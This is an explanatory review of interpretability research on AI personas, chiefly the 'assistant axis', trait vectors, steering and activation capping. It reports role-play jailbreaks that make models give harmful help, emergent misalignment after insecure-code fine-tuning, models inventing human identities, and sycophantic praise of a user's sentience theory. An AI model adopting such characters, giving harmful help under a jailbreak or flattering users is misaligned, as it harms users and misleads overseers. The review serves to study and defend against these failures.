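# The internal form of an AI character: one axis, separate traits or a region of persona space

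## Characters, activations and what would count as a definite structure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most people use one through a chat product that answers like a polite, well-read helper, but the same network can also write as a pirate, a grieving widow or a hostile spaceship computer. Each of these is a character, a recognisable profile of traits, values and manner that most researchers call a persona. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for characters in the numbers a model computes while it writes, and they have reached three different accounts of what a character is at that level. The difference matters in practice because researchers already use such measurements to monitor and correct models.

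Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that "persona" has no precise definition yet and that recent work uses it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reserve the word for a stable profile that can be identified again in a new context and that makes sense as somebody with broadly coherent beliefs and values. They use "role" for something that can be much less substantial, a part the model plays because it was prompted to, perhaps with little underlying change.

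### Where the characters come from

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Much of that text is by or about people, and predicting what someone will write next is hard without some model of who they are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a base model has to take account of David's ambitions and Linda's ignorance.

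A program generates text by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. If the text so far is a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say, so a base model is already a rough chatbot. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues to make helpful, accurate answers more probable and harmful ones less probable. The model then responds as this helpful character, called the default Assistant, even when the prompt doesn't describe it.

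The older of the two accounts of this arrangement that have shaped the field is the simulator view, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) set out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, chiefly with base models in mind. They treat the model and its sampling program together as a simulator of characters. On this view, the simulator maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range, but the simulator never commits to one character. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. If a chatbot is asked to think of an object and the player gives up guessing, it will name something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had fixed on an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on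 whether the network explicitly represents characters. The analogy also fits post-trained chat models less well, because the same helpful character returns in each conversation. Beckmann and Butlin's main objection to the simulator view is therefore that it treats every character as equally fleeting when at least one is clearly privileged.

The newer account, the persona selection model, comes from three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It holds that pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and that one can view post-training as updating this distribution on evidence. An example in which the Assistant gives answer y to input x adds weight to every hypothesis that predicted y. This effect could be strong, as some invented figures show. Suppose the model starts with 90% on an honest Assistant and 10% on a malicious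 one, and that an honest programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. A single training example of unrequested insecure code then raises the weight on the malicious hypothesis to about 85%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it and the weights would hardly change.

This is how the account explains emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly on other tasks too. It also explains why the effect goes away when the training prompts explicitly request the insecure code.

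Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout pretraining. They found internal directions for traits such as "evil" within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and those early directions still altered the behaviour of the finished chat model. Post-training therefore seems to draw on representations that already exist, but it is still needed to bring out a particular persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to build in a desired persona from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on ConstitutionEval, a multiple-choice test, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that chance could easily produce. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training.

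Marks and colleagues caution that such evidence may be skewed, because representations left over from pretraining may be easier for current methods to read than new ones. Researchers would then keep finding the old ones and overrate the theory. They also leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the Assistant is a mask worn by something with its own aims; at the other, it is a person inside a neutral simulation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, adds that longer post-training may make future models less persona-like.

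Neither account settles what a character is internally. The persona selection model describes a distribution over personas that keeps changing during the conversation, and it explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts. The model could be correct even if nothing in the network could properly be called "the Assistant".

### Activations and directions

Researchers look for such a structure by recording the network's activations. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this list builds up. Each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own output back in, so the total at any point is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Real models use hundreds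 to tens of thousands of numbers per token, but a model with two can illustrate the sum. If the token starts as (1, 0), the first layer adds (2, 1) and the second adds (0, 3), the activation is then (3, 4). By Pythagoras' theorem, its length is 5.

The individual numbers may not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers instead look for a direction, a fixed pattern along which activations can vary. They usually find one by subtracting one average activation from another. Suppose the toy model's activations average (5, 4) when it answers as the default Assistant and (1, 1) when it plays assorted roles. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

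Projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction, then adding the results. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.8, 0.6), this gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. The Assistant average projects to 6.4 and the role average to 1.4, so this activation is on the Assistant's side of the midpoint, 3.9.

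Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores length. It is the dot product divided by both lengths, so for (3, 4) and (0.8, 0.6) it is (3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / (5 × 1) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite direction, and 0 a right angle, as between (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.4 between two directions in a real model is therefore a substantial resemblance, even though the angle between them, 66 degrees, would look large in two dimensions.

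Steering turns measurement into experiment. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model is writing, and compares the text with what it writes undisturbed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the push to the typical length of activations at that layer:

new activation = old activation + c × μ × (v / length of v)

where v is the direction, μ the typical length and c the chosen strength. With μ = 5 and c = −0.4, the toy push has length 2 and points away from the Assistant. It takes (1.6, 1.2) from (3, 4), leaving (1.4, 2.8), and the projection drops from 4.8 to 2.8.

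The last tool, principal component analysis, doesn't require choosing a contrast in advance. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If four roles have average activations (4, 1), (−2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), their mean is (1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared horizontal distances sum to 18 and the squared vertical distances to 2, so the first component is the horizontal direction (1, 0), which accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the variation.

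Two features of this example carry over to real models. The first component is related to the Assistant direction (0.8, 0.6) but not identical to it, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. It also depends on which roles the researcher chose. If the researcher had chosen ten near-identical roles at each of the last two points, the vertical total would be 20 and the first component would have rotated by 90 degrees, even though the model was the same.

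### Three pictures of a character

In the first picture, a character is a position on a single line, the assistant axis described in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which runs from role-play in general to the default Assistant. In the second, it is a set of readings on separate vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and humour. In the third, it is a region of a low-dimensional persona space that the model tends to enter and resists leaving. Beckmann and Butlin put this forward as the last of three hypotheses.

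There may be other pictures besides these three, which all rely on straight lines through activation space. *PersonaManifold* (2026) collected activations for about 2,000 personas. It treats those activations as lying on a curved surface and steers along the curve.

### Five tests for a definite structure

The field has no agreed standard for when one of these pictures shows that a character is a definite internal structure. The five tests below are this reference's own working tests, and a candidate can pass some and fail others.

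A structure should be recoverable, meaning that different methods and different samples find the same thing. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, in effect tested this on the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B, an open model with wide language coverage. They computed the axis twice in English, and the two results had a cosine of 0.969. When they translated the prompts into 30 other languages and recomputed the axis, its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. The axis is therefore fairly recoverable within a language, but across languages there is a family of related axes, and treating them as a single assistant axis is a choice.

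A definite structure should be causal: changing it should change the character, and a push of the same size in a random direction should not. Many steering experiments provide this kind of evidence, but quite different directions can have nearly the same effect, so successful steering does not show that a researcher has found *the* direction. The earliest trait vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones but still steered the finished model. Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the Assistant under a role-play jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. Each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

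The structure must also be specific enough to separate this character from others, and one number may not be enough for that. In the toy model, the activations (1, 2) and (2.5, 0) are well apart, but both project to exactly 2 on the Assistant direction. A pirate and a ghost could likewise have the same projection on a real axis. An engineer could then tell from the projection that the model had left the Assistant character, but not which character it had adopted.

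A character is bounded only if there is a fact about when the model is in it and when it is not. Beckmann and Butlin name two marks of a natural boundary: the model converges on the region and resists leaving it. A threshold that someone has chosen is a much weaker kind of boundary. Lu and colleagues set a floor on the projection along the assistant axis as a safety measure, and placed it where it gave the best tradeoff between safety and capability. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's default state, with no role prompt, against the English floor and found that it fell below that floor in all 30 other languages. If the floor marked the edge of the Assistant, the model would be out of character whenever it answered an ordinary question in Spanish.

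Lastly, a structure should be unified, meaning it should explain why the character's traits occur together. This is the hardest of the five, because a good summary is easily mistaken for an explanation. The 90% in the toy example shows that the four roles differ mainly in one way, but not why. Under the persona selection model, the traits occur together because people in the training text who plant security holes also tend to be malicious in other ways, and the network has learned this. But a network could store that pattern in a single representation that drives all the traits, or in a dozen separate ones that the same training data happens to shift together. Marks and colleagues cite one result supporting a single representation, a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and turning it up or down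 strengthens or suppresses misaligned behaviour in general.

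## How the assistant axis is found

Lu and colleagues found the assistant axis in two steps. They first used principal component analysis to map several hundred role-played characters, leaving out the default Assistant, and saw that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled it. They then defined the axis directly by subtracting one average from another. Only the first step tests whether resemblance to the Assistant is the main difference among characters, because the second produces an assistant axis by definition.

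### From prompts to role vectors

The three models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the network and record what happens inside it. The researchers worked with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to list 275 human and non-human roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation starts, for example to act as a programmer who loves debugging.

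Each model then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 per model. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters; one is about how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Every role got the same questions, so differences between the roles' average activations can't come from the questions. The researchers also collected 1,200 replies from the default Assistant, using the same questions once with no system prompt and four times with prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

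Models don't always play the role they are asked to, so the language model gpt-4.1-mini judged each reply on a scale from 0 to 3. A refusal got 0. A reply got 1 if the model said it couldn't be the role but offered to help anyway, and 2 if it still identified itself as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. It got 3 if the model played the role fully, for instance by not mentioning that it was an AI or by giving itself another name. Lu and colleagues reduced these scores to three labels: no role-playing, somewhat role-playing (2) and fully role-playing (3).

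The researchers discarded the replies with no role-playing and, for each role, separated the replies that fully played it from those that somewhat played it. For each group with at least ten replies, they computed a role vector by averaging the residual stream at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of those replies. One role can therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This produced 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

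An activation at any one token depends heavily on the current word and sentence. Averaging over a thousand replies largely cancels out these details and leaves what the replies have in common. That may include the character, but it also includes vocabulary, tone and formatting, and the procedure does not separate them.

### The first component

In Gemma, the first principal component runs from bohemian, trickster and bard at one end to engineer, analyst and researcher at the other. In Llama, it runs from ghost, hermit and wraith to interpreter, tutor and evaluator. The two contrasts look similar, but their directions can't be compared by cosine because the models' activation spaces have no coordinates in common. Lu and colleagues instead correlated the roles' loadings across models, where a role's loading is the cosine between its vector and the component. For the first component, the correlation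 is above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement drops quickly on later components. On the second, Qwen and Llama still correlate at 0.89, but both correlate with Gemma at less than 0.61.

The researchers then projected the default Assistant's average activation onto these components. They had computed the components without it, so its position was not fixed in advance. They measured its distance from the nearest end of the range of roles as a fraction of that range, so the midpoint would be 0.5. The distance is 0.03 on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the rest of the top ten. The Assistant is therefore near an extreme only on the first of these components, which is the main reason for interpreting that component as similarity to the Assistant.

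The agreement between the three models is impressive, but they all played the same roles and answered the same questions. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the 240 questions but changed the roles. Their 75 social roles span five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to nations and global bodies, represented by figures such as the World Bank's president. With these roles, the first component is social scale. In Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues had also used, the first component at the middle layer accounted for 46% of the variation among roles and had a cosine of 0.98 with the direction from small-scale to large-scale roles. The default Assistant was nearest the middle level rather than at an end. In two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the scale direction and the assistant axis was only 0.23 and 0.35, respectively.

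So the same network gives a different first component when the set of characters changes, as it did in the toy example. This doesn't make the original finding an accident, since a set that runs from leviathans to consultants covers much more of what a model can play than a set of officials and parents does. But the first component is always the main way in which the chosen characters differ.

Even the original set of roles doesn't always produce the pattern. Lu and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size and from the same family as Llama 3.3 70B. In Llama 3.1, the first component did not clearly distinguish Assistant-like roles, and the default Assistant did not project to one end of it.

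### The contrast vector

For the rest of their experiments they used a simpler definition, calculated separately at every layer:

assistant axis = (average default activation) − (average of all "fully role-playing" role vectors)

This difference is the contrast vector. Its cosine with the first component is above 0.60 at every layer in all three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. That is a very strong resemblance in a space with so many dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 still means an angle of about 45 degrees, with only about half of the contrast vector's squared length lying along the first component.

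A small example shows where the other half could come from. Three roles lie at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the default lies at (3, 3). The roles vary only horizontally, so the first component is (1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so the contrast vector is (3, 3), and its cosine with the first component is 0.71. The default's vertical coordinate separates it from every role, but principal component analysis misses this because the roles don't differ from each other vertically. In a real model, the vertical direction might be something like a first-person voice with an invented past, which all fully played characters could share and the default Assistant would lack.

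Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because a model's first component isn't guaranteed to have the right meaning. They give Llama 3.1 70B as an example of a model where it doesn't. The first component also worked less well than the contrast vector for their safety intervention. In their January abstract, they described the assistant axis as the leading component of persona space. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they report only that the models' activation space contains an assistant axis.

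A contrast vector always exists, because subtracting any two different averages gives a direction. The same formula with a pirate in place of the default Assistant would give a pirate axis. The first principal component might not have lined up with the Assistant, so the fact that it does is a finding. Any claim that the contrast vector matters therefore has to rest on its match with the first component or on what happens when researchers steer with it.

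The definition is at least stable. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the English axis for Qwen3-32B from 30 roles and 50 questions sampled at random from the published lists, and their version had a cosine of 0.964 with the original. They also measured the default with no system prompt, so the axis can't depend much on the prompts telling the model to be itself. But they kept the rule that only fully role-playing replies count, so any bias from it would appear in both versions.

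### What the judge's labels may build in

That rule and the split between "fully" and "somewhat" deserve more attention. The scoring rubric and the number of vectors, both given in the appendices, together suggest that the labels could help create the pattern. This is an inference; Lu and colleagues don't discuss the possibility.

There were 275 roles but up to 463 vectors per model, so many roles must have entered the analysis twice. The minimum number of such roles for each model is its vector total minus 275.

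| Model | Role vectors | Roles entering twice (at least) | Share of vectors from those roles (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 173 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 463 | 188 | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 102 | 54% |

The two points in each of these pairs come from the same role and the same list of questions. Under the rubric, they differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI. The analysis therefore receives a hundred or more pairs of points separated by the same criterion, which is close to what the first component supposedly measures.

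Whether this matters depends on how far apart the two versions of a role are. The toy roles in the previous section lay at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) around their mean, and their first component was horizontal. Suppose each role is now included twice, with the "somewhat" version 3 units higher and the "fully" version 3 units lower. The squared vertical distances then sum to 76 and the horizontal ones to 36, so the first component becomes vertical, although the roles are the same. If the shift is 1 unit instead of 3, the sums are 12 and 36 and the component stays horizontal. Lu and colleagues give no figure for the real gap. Rerunning the analysis with one vector per role would settle the matter with little extra work.

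Qin and colleagues used one vector per role, and their default persona fell in the middle of the range. But they also changed the set of roles, so their result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The contrast vector contains no such pairs, since it uses only the "fully" vectors, but the same problem affects it more directly. It is based on the difference between default replies, in which the model is free to mention that it is an AI, and replies that the judge accepted partly because they didn't mention it. Some of the difference between the averages could come from whether the replies include sentences like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions."

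There is evidence that the axis reflects more than whether the model admits to being an AI. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, a procedure with no "fully" or "somewhat" label, the first component again had Assistant-like qualities at one end. Yoo and colleagues examined the axis itself with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. In 26 of their 31 languages, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies". The Assistant end favoured nouns related to assistance, while the opposite end was mostly Chinese literary terms. This looks more like a difference between giving advice and writing fiction, since one would expect words about AI to come first if the axis were chiefly about admitting to being one.

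The labels may also track something real. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The researchers compared the default Assistant with four role-played characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. The role-played characters kept a good deal of the Assistant, while the story characters kept very little. At the middle of the three layers examined, the Assistant shared 44 features with the role-play but only 7 with the stories.

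Danilov and colleagues also found features that switch the model between a detached manner and an immersed one, in which it writes from inside the character. They call the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode and consider it a counterpart of movement along the assistant axis. Their key findings held up in Llama-3.1-8B, though both models are small and the test messages were all emotional. If they are right, "fully" and "somewhat" label two states that differ inside the network, and the difference found by principal component analysis would be real. But the axis would then measure immersion, meaning how far the model has stopped speaking as an AI playing a character. A model could be deeply immersed in a calm, methodical, helpful character, and it would be odd to call that character unlike the Assistant.

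### The comparison with a base model

Lu and colleagues also tested whether post-training creates the first component or whether it is already there after pretraining. They used Gemma 2 27B, the only one of the three main models with an openly available base version. Because the base model isn't trained to play roles on instruction, they ran the post-trained model's replies through the base model, recorded its activations and repeated the rest of the pipeline.

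The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the trained model, and the default again projected to one end of the first component. The researchers conclude that these ways of telling characters apart probably exist in base models and come from the pretraining text. Anthropic puts this more strongly in its summary of the research, reporting that the axes extracted from base and trained models "looked very similar". Anthropic doesn't mention in the summary that the text used for the comparison came from the trained model.

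That omission matters because both networks were reading the same words. A ghost's replies might be full of mist and sighing, and an evaluator's full of bullet points. Any decent language model will process these differently, and a base model and its post-trained version are so closely related that they will probably do so in much the same way. The matching components may therefore partly reflect the style of the text. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from the procedure in the appendix. The result does show that the base model can already distinguish these kinds of text along nearly the same directions as the post-trained model. It doesn't show whether the base model would arrange its characters that way when writing the text itself.

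The appendix also reports that each role's vectors in the base and trained models have a cosine above 0.99. This is hard to interpret without the cosine between two different roles in the same model, which the researchers don't give. Average activations often share a large common part, which alone pushes cosines towards 1. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine of 0.998 even though their second coordinates are opposite. The component cosines are more informative because principal component analysis subtracts the mean first. The appendix's role lists for the base model are identical to the main text's lists for the trained model, so the column headings may be swapped.

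Qin and colleagues separated role from style in their two 8B models by changing only the role prompt and keeping the text fixed. They placed each of the 75 role prompts before the same questions, added a reply that the default Assistant had written earlier, and recorded the activations as the model processed that reply. The roles' order in the activations still closely matched their order by social scale, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama (1 would be perfect agreement). The activations therefore carry information about the role that isn't in the words of the reply.

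The amount may be small, however. In a related test, Qin and colleagues matched roles by topic and varied their emotional tone and formality separately from their scale. At the end of the role prompt, scale explained 94% of the variation left after these controls in Qwen and 74% in Llama. During the fixed reply, it explained 3.6% and 15%. If the assistant axis behaves similarly, much of what a role vector captures when the model writes freely would be features of the text it produces. Lu and colleagues report no fixed-text control for their axis, and adding one would be among the most useful further experiments.

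Better evidence that the axis has roots in pretraining comes from experiments in which the base model produces its own text. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end of an axis taken from the trained versions, the models more often described themselves in roles such as therapist or consultant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide further evidence by showing that trait directions found early in training still steered the finished chat model, a result that held in a second open model family, Apertus. Because those directions were for individual traits, they support an early origin for the traits more than for the axis.

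### The doubts of Lu and colleagues

The researchers acknowledge several of the limits above. They write that their list of roles is probably incomplete, that their prompts draw the roles out imperfectly, and that their data probably misses some dimensions of persona. They interpreted the components after the first mostly by looking at which roles lay at each end, and they say that a proper interpretation would need steering experiments and quantitative tests. Other AI models played the users in their long conversations, so the drift they observed may not match what real people would cause.

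The choice of models is another limit. All three are dense networks, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers turned off its thinking mode. None was a frontier model even when the paper appeared. The leading chat products of late 2026 are far more capable and go through much longer post-training. It is an open question whether the same pipeline would give the same first component in them.

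Lu and colleagues' most basic doubt is about their assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a linear direction, which they write "is likely flawed". Many concepts seem to have linear representations, but a model may store some information in other ways, and parts of the Assistant may be encoded in the network's weights without showing up explicitly in its activations. The researchers' methods could not have revealed such a flaw, because subtracting two averages and principal component analysis both give straight directions whatever the shape of the data.

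## What changes when a model is moved along the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues steered their three trained models and two base models along the assistant axis, at every token in a middle layer.

### Away from the Assistant and back

One test measured how fully a model takes on a role. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models that haven't been moved along the axis usually keep their own identity when playing these roles, for instance by offering legal advice as a language model. Each role came with four system prompts and five questions such as "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?" Another language model, deepseek-v3, judged who seemed to be speaking.

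All three models took on new identities more often when steered away from the Assistant, but the kinds of identity differed. Qwen tended to claim to be human. When prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, unsteered Qwen answered that it was Qwen, a language model, while steered Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and more often took on nonhuman identities. Llama was the most likely to abandon the Assistant identity, and it took on human and nonhuman characters equally often.

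Pushing the models harder along the axis made their style mystical and theatrical, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. Llama, in the role of a planner, gave its name as Ka'zion after "pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos". Qwen also shifted towards this style at the extreme, but it kept inventing human lives for itself as well.

The far end of the axis is an average over several hundred roles, so pushing a model that way removes the Assistant without specifying the mystic or any other replacement. After a gentle push, the replacement seems to come from the system prompt, so a model prompted to be a debugger becomes a human debugger. After a hard push, it seems to depend more on the model. The strange prose could just be damage, since very strong steering also degraded the output in another test. But Danilov and colleagues saw bizarre, theatrical behaviour without steering in two small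 models when users expressed strong emotion to the default Assistant. Their Gemma model switched into it at once, while their Llama model drifted into it over several turns.

Steering towards the Assistant makes models harder to misuse. Lu and colleagues tested this on three models with 1,100 jailbreaks, each of which gives the model a character willing to do harm and then asks that character a question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions without the character. Steering significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly without making the models refuse. For example, when Qwen played a business owner who evades tax, it recommended offshore companies to cut overheads, but with steering it suggested negotiating with suppliers.

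Yoo and colleagues got a similar result in nine languages with a different jailbreak. On their scale, a push of 0.75 towards the Assistant cut the rate of clear harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, while a push of 0.5 away from it raised the rate only to 57.7%. The pushes differ in size, but Lu and colleagues also saw only a slight rise when they steered away. The jailbreak probably already causes most of the effect by naming a harmful character, so moving the model further from the Assistant adds little.

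### Base models

A base model has no trained identity to ask about, so Lu and colleagues gave it the start of a sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along axes taken from the trained versions, and collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other changes appeared in only one of the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

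The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. None of their ten labels for a speaker's job is for an AI or a computer program, so the classification could not have shown such a character clearly. But they wrote the labels after summarising the continuations, so AI speakers were probably rare.

The kind of helper that appears depends on the exact steering direction. Steering base Gemma along the first principal component instead of the assistant axis produced a sharper rise in professional occupations and made mental-health occupations less common.

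### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes on every token, including those in perfectly good answers, and can make the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which pushes only when the projection on the axis is too low:

new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the chosen limit, which is a floor despite the name. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the difference is −3, so the formula subtracts −3v. This adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, so the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0 and the activation stays the same.

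In the toy model from earlier, the activations (1, 2) and (2.5, 0) both project to 2 on the direction (0.8, 0.6). A floor of 5 moves them to (3.4, 3.8) and (4.9, 1.8). Both now project to 5, but the gap between them hasn't changed. If one was a pirate and the other a ghost, capping has moved both closer to the Assistant but no closer to each other.

Capping had useful effects only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. They report results for two of the models, with caps on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. At the best settings, harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic puts the fall at roughly 50% in its summary. Performance did not suffer on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a 60% cut from starting rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would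 still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

The figure may also be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the best settings by comparing many combinations of layers and floors on the jailbreaks and benchmarks, and they don't describe a separate set of prompts for the final measurement. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of a closely related steering method, warns that settings that look safe on the data used to choose them may fail once they are fixed.

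The researchers checked the chosen settings on several long conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen responded with appropriate caution. The researchers replayed the user's original messages word for word, so the comparison doesn't show how a user would have reacted to the more careful replies.

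Capping may not help when the model itself has changed, though the evidence for this is weaker. In a project description on Manifund, a grant-funding site, researchers write that the published caps did not reliably remove misalignment from fine-tuned versions of Qwen. They aren't confident in this result, partly because the axis came from the model before fine-tuning.

### Where the floor lies

Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 replies, which they note is close to the Assistant's own mean. This is puzzling because percentiles normally count up from the lowest value, which here would be the role-playing end. Three quarters of the replies would then be more Assistant-like than the average Assistant reply, although the default Assistant lies almost at the end of the first component.

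The two measurements aren't strictly comparable. The position on the first component compares the Assistant with averages for whole roles at the middle layer, while the percentile comes from single replies, and the best caps were at later layers. The researchers count about 330,000 replies from the role prompts and 576,000 from the parallel study of traits, which involved no role. A model instructed to be methodical might well score higher than the default. But even if all the trait replies scored higher, nearly a third of the role replies would also have to for the percentile to hold.

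A simpler explanation may be that the researchers counted percentiles down from the Assistant end. They don't state which way they counted, but in the appendix they call the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th when discussing caps on the first component, which they calibrated in the same way. For a floor, that is true only if they counted in that direction. Only a quarter of the replies would then lie above the floor, and the Assistant's mean would be in the upper part of the range, as the first component would suggest.

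Either way, the floor is near the Assistant's average and well above the bottom of its normal range. If default replies are spread evenly around their mean, about half of them fall below the floor and are pushed up, though often only slightly. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only outside the normal range. The benchmark results suggest that these extra pushes do little harm, but they act on a model that is still in character. A floor this high may help explain why Yoo and colleagues found the default state below it in 30 languages.

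### Angels, demons and distance

Models also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested mostly stayed in the Assistant's range when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

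To test whether a model's position on the assistant axis matters for safety, the researchers combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions and recorded the projection of each reply onto the axis. They then followed each of these 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The correlation between the projection of the first reply and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. A linear relationship with position therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate, which is the square of the correlation.

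Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, but among models far from it, the rate varied widely by role. "Angel" and "demon" are a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. This pair is a real case of what the pirate and ghost showed in the toy example.

A projection near the Assistant end of the axis is therefore fairly good evidence that the model will behave as the Assistant does. A low projection indicates only roughly how far the model is from the Assistant, and very little about any other character.

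A given distance from the default state may not mean the same thing in every language. Yoo and colleagues found that jailbroken replies that gave clear harmful help were, on average, 0.080 typical activation lengths from the default state in widely used languages and 0.057 in languages with little text online. These averages cover only two widely used languages and three with little text online, and their error ranges overlap slightly.

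Evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that which character a model moves towards matters more than how far it moves from its default. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two kinds of movement in eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. One is movement back towards the base model, a general loss of what post-training added, and the other is movement towards one specific misaligned character. Broad misalignment was associated with movement towards the misaligned character. The direction back to the base model differs from the assistant axis, but both describe movement away from the trained default without specifying which character the model moves towards.

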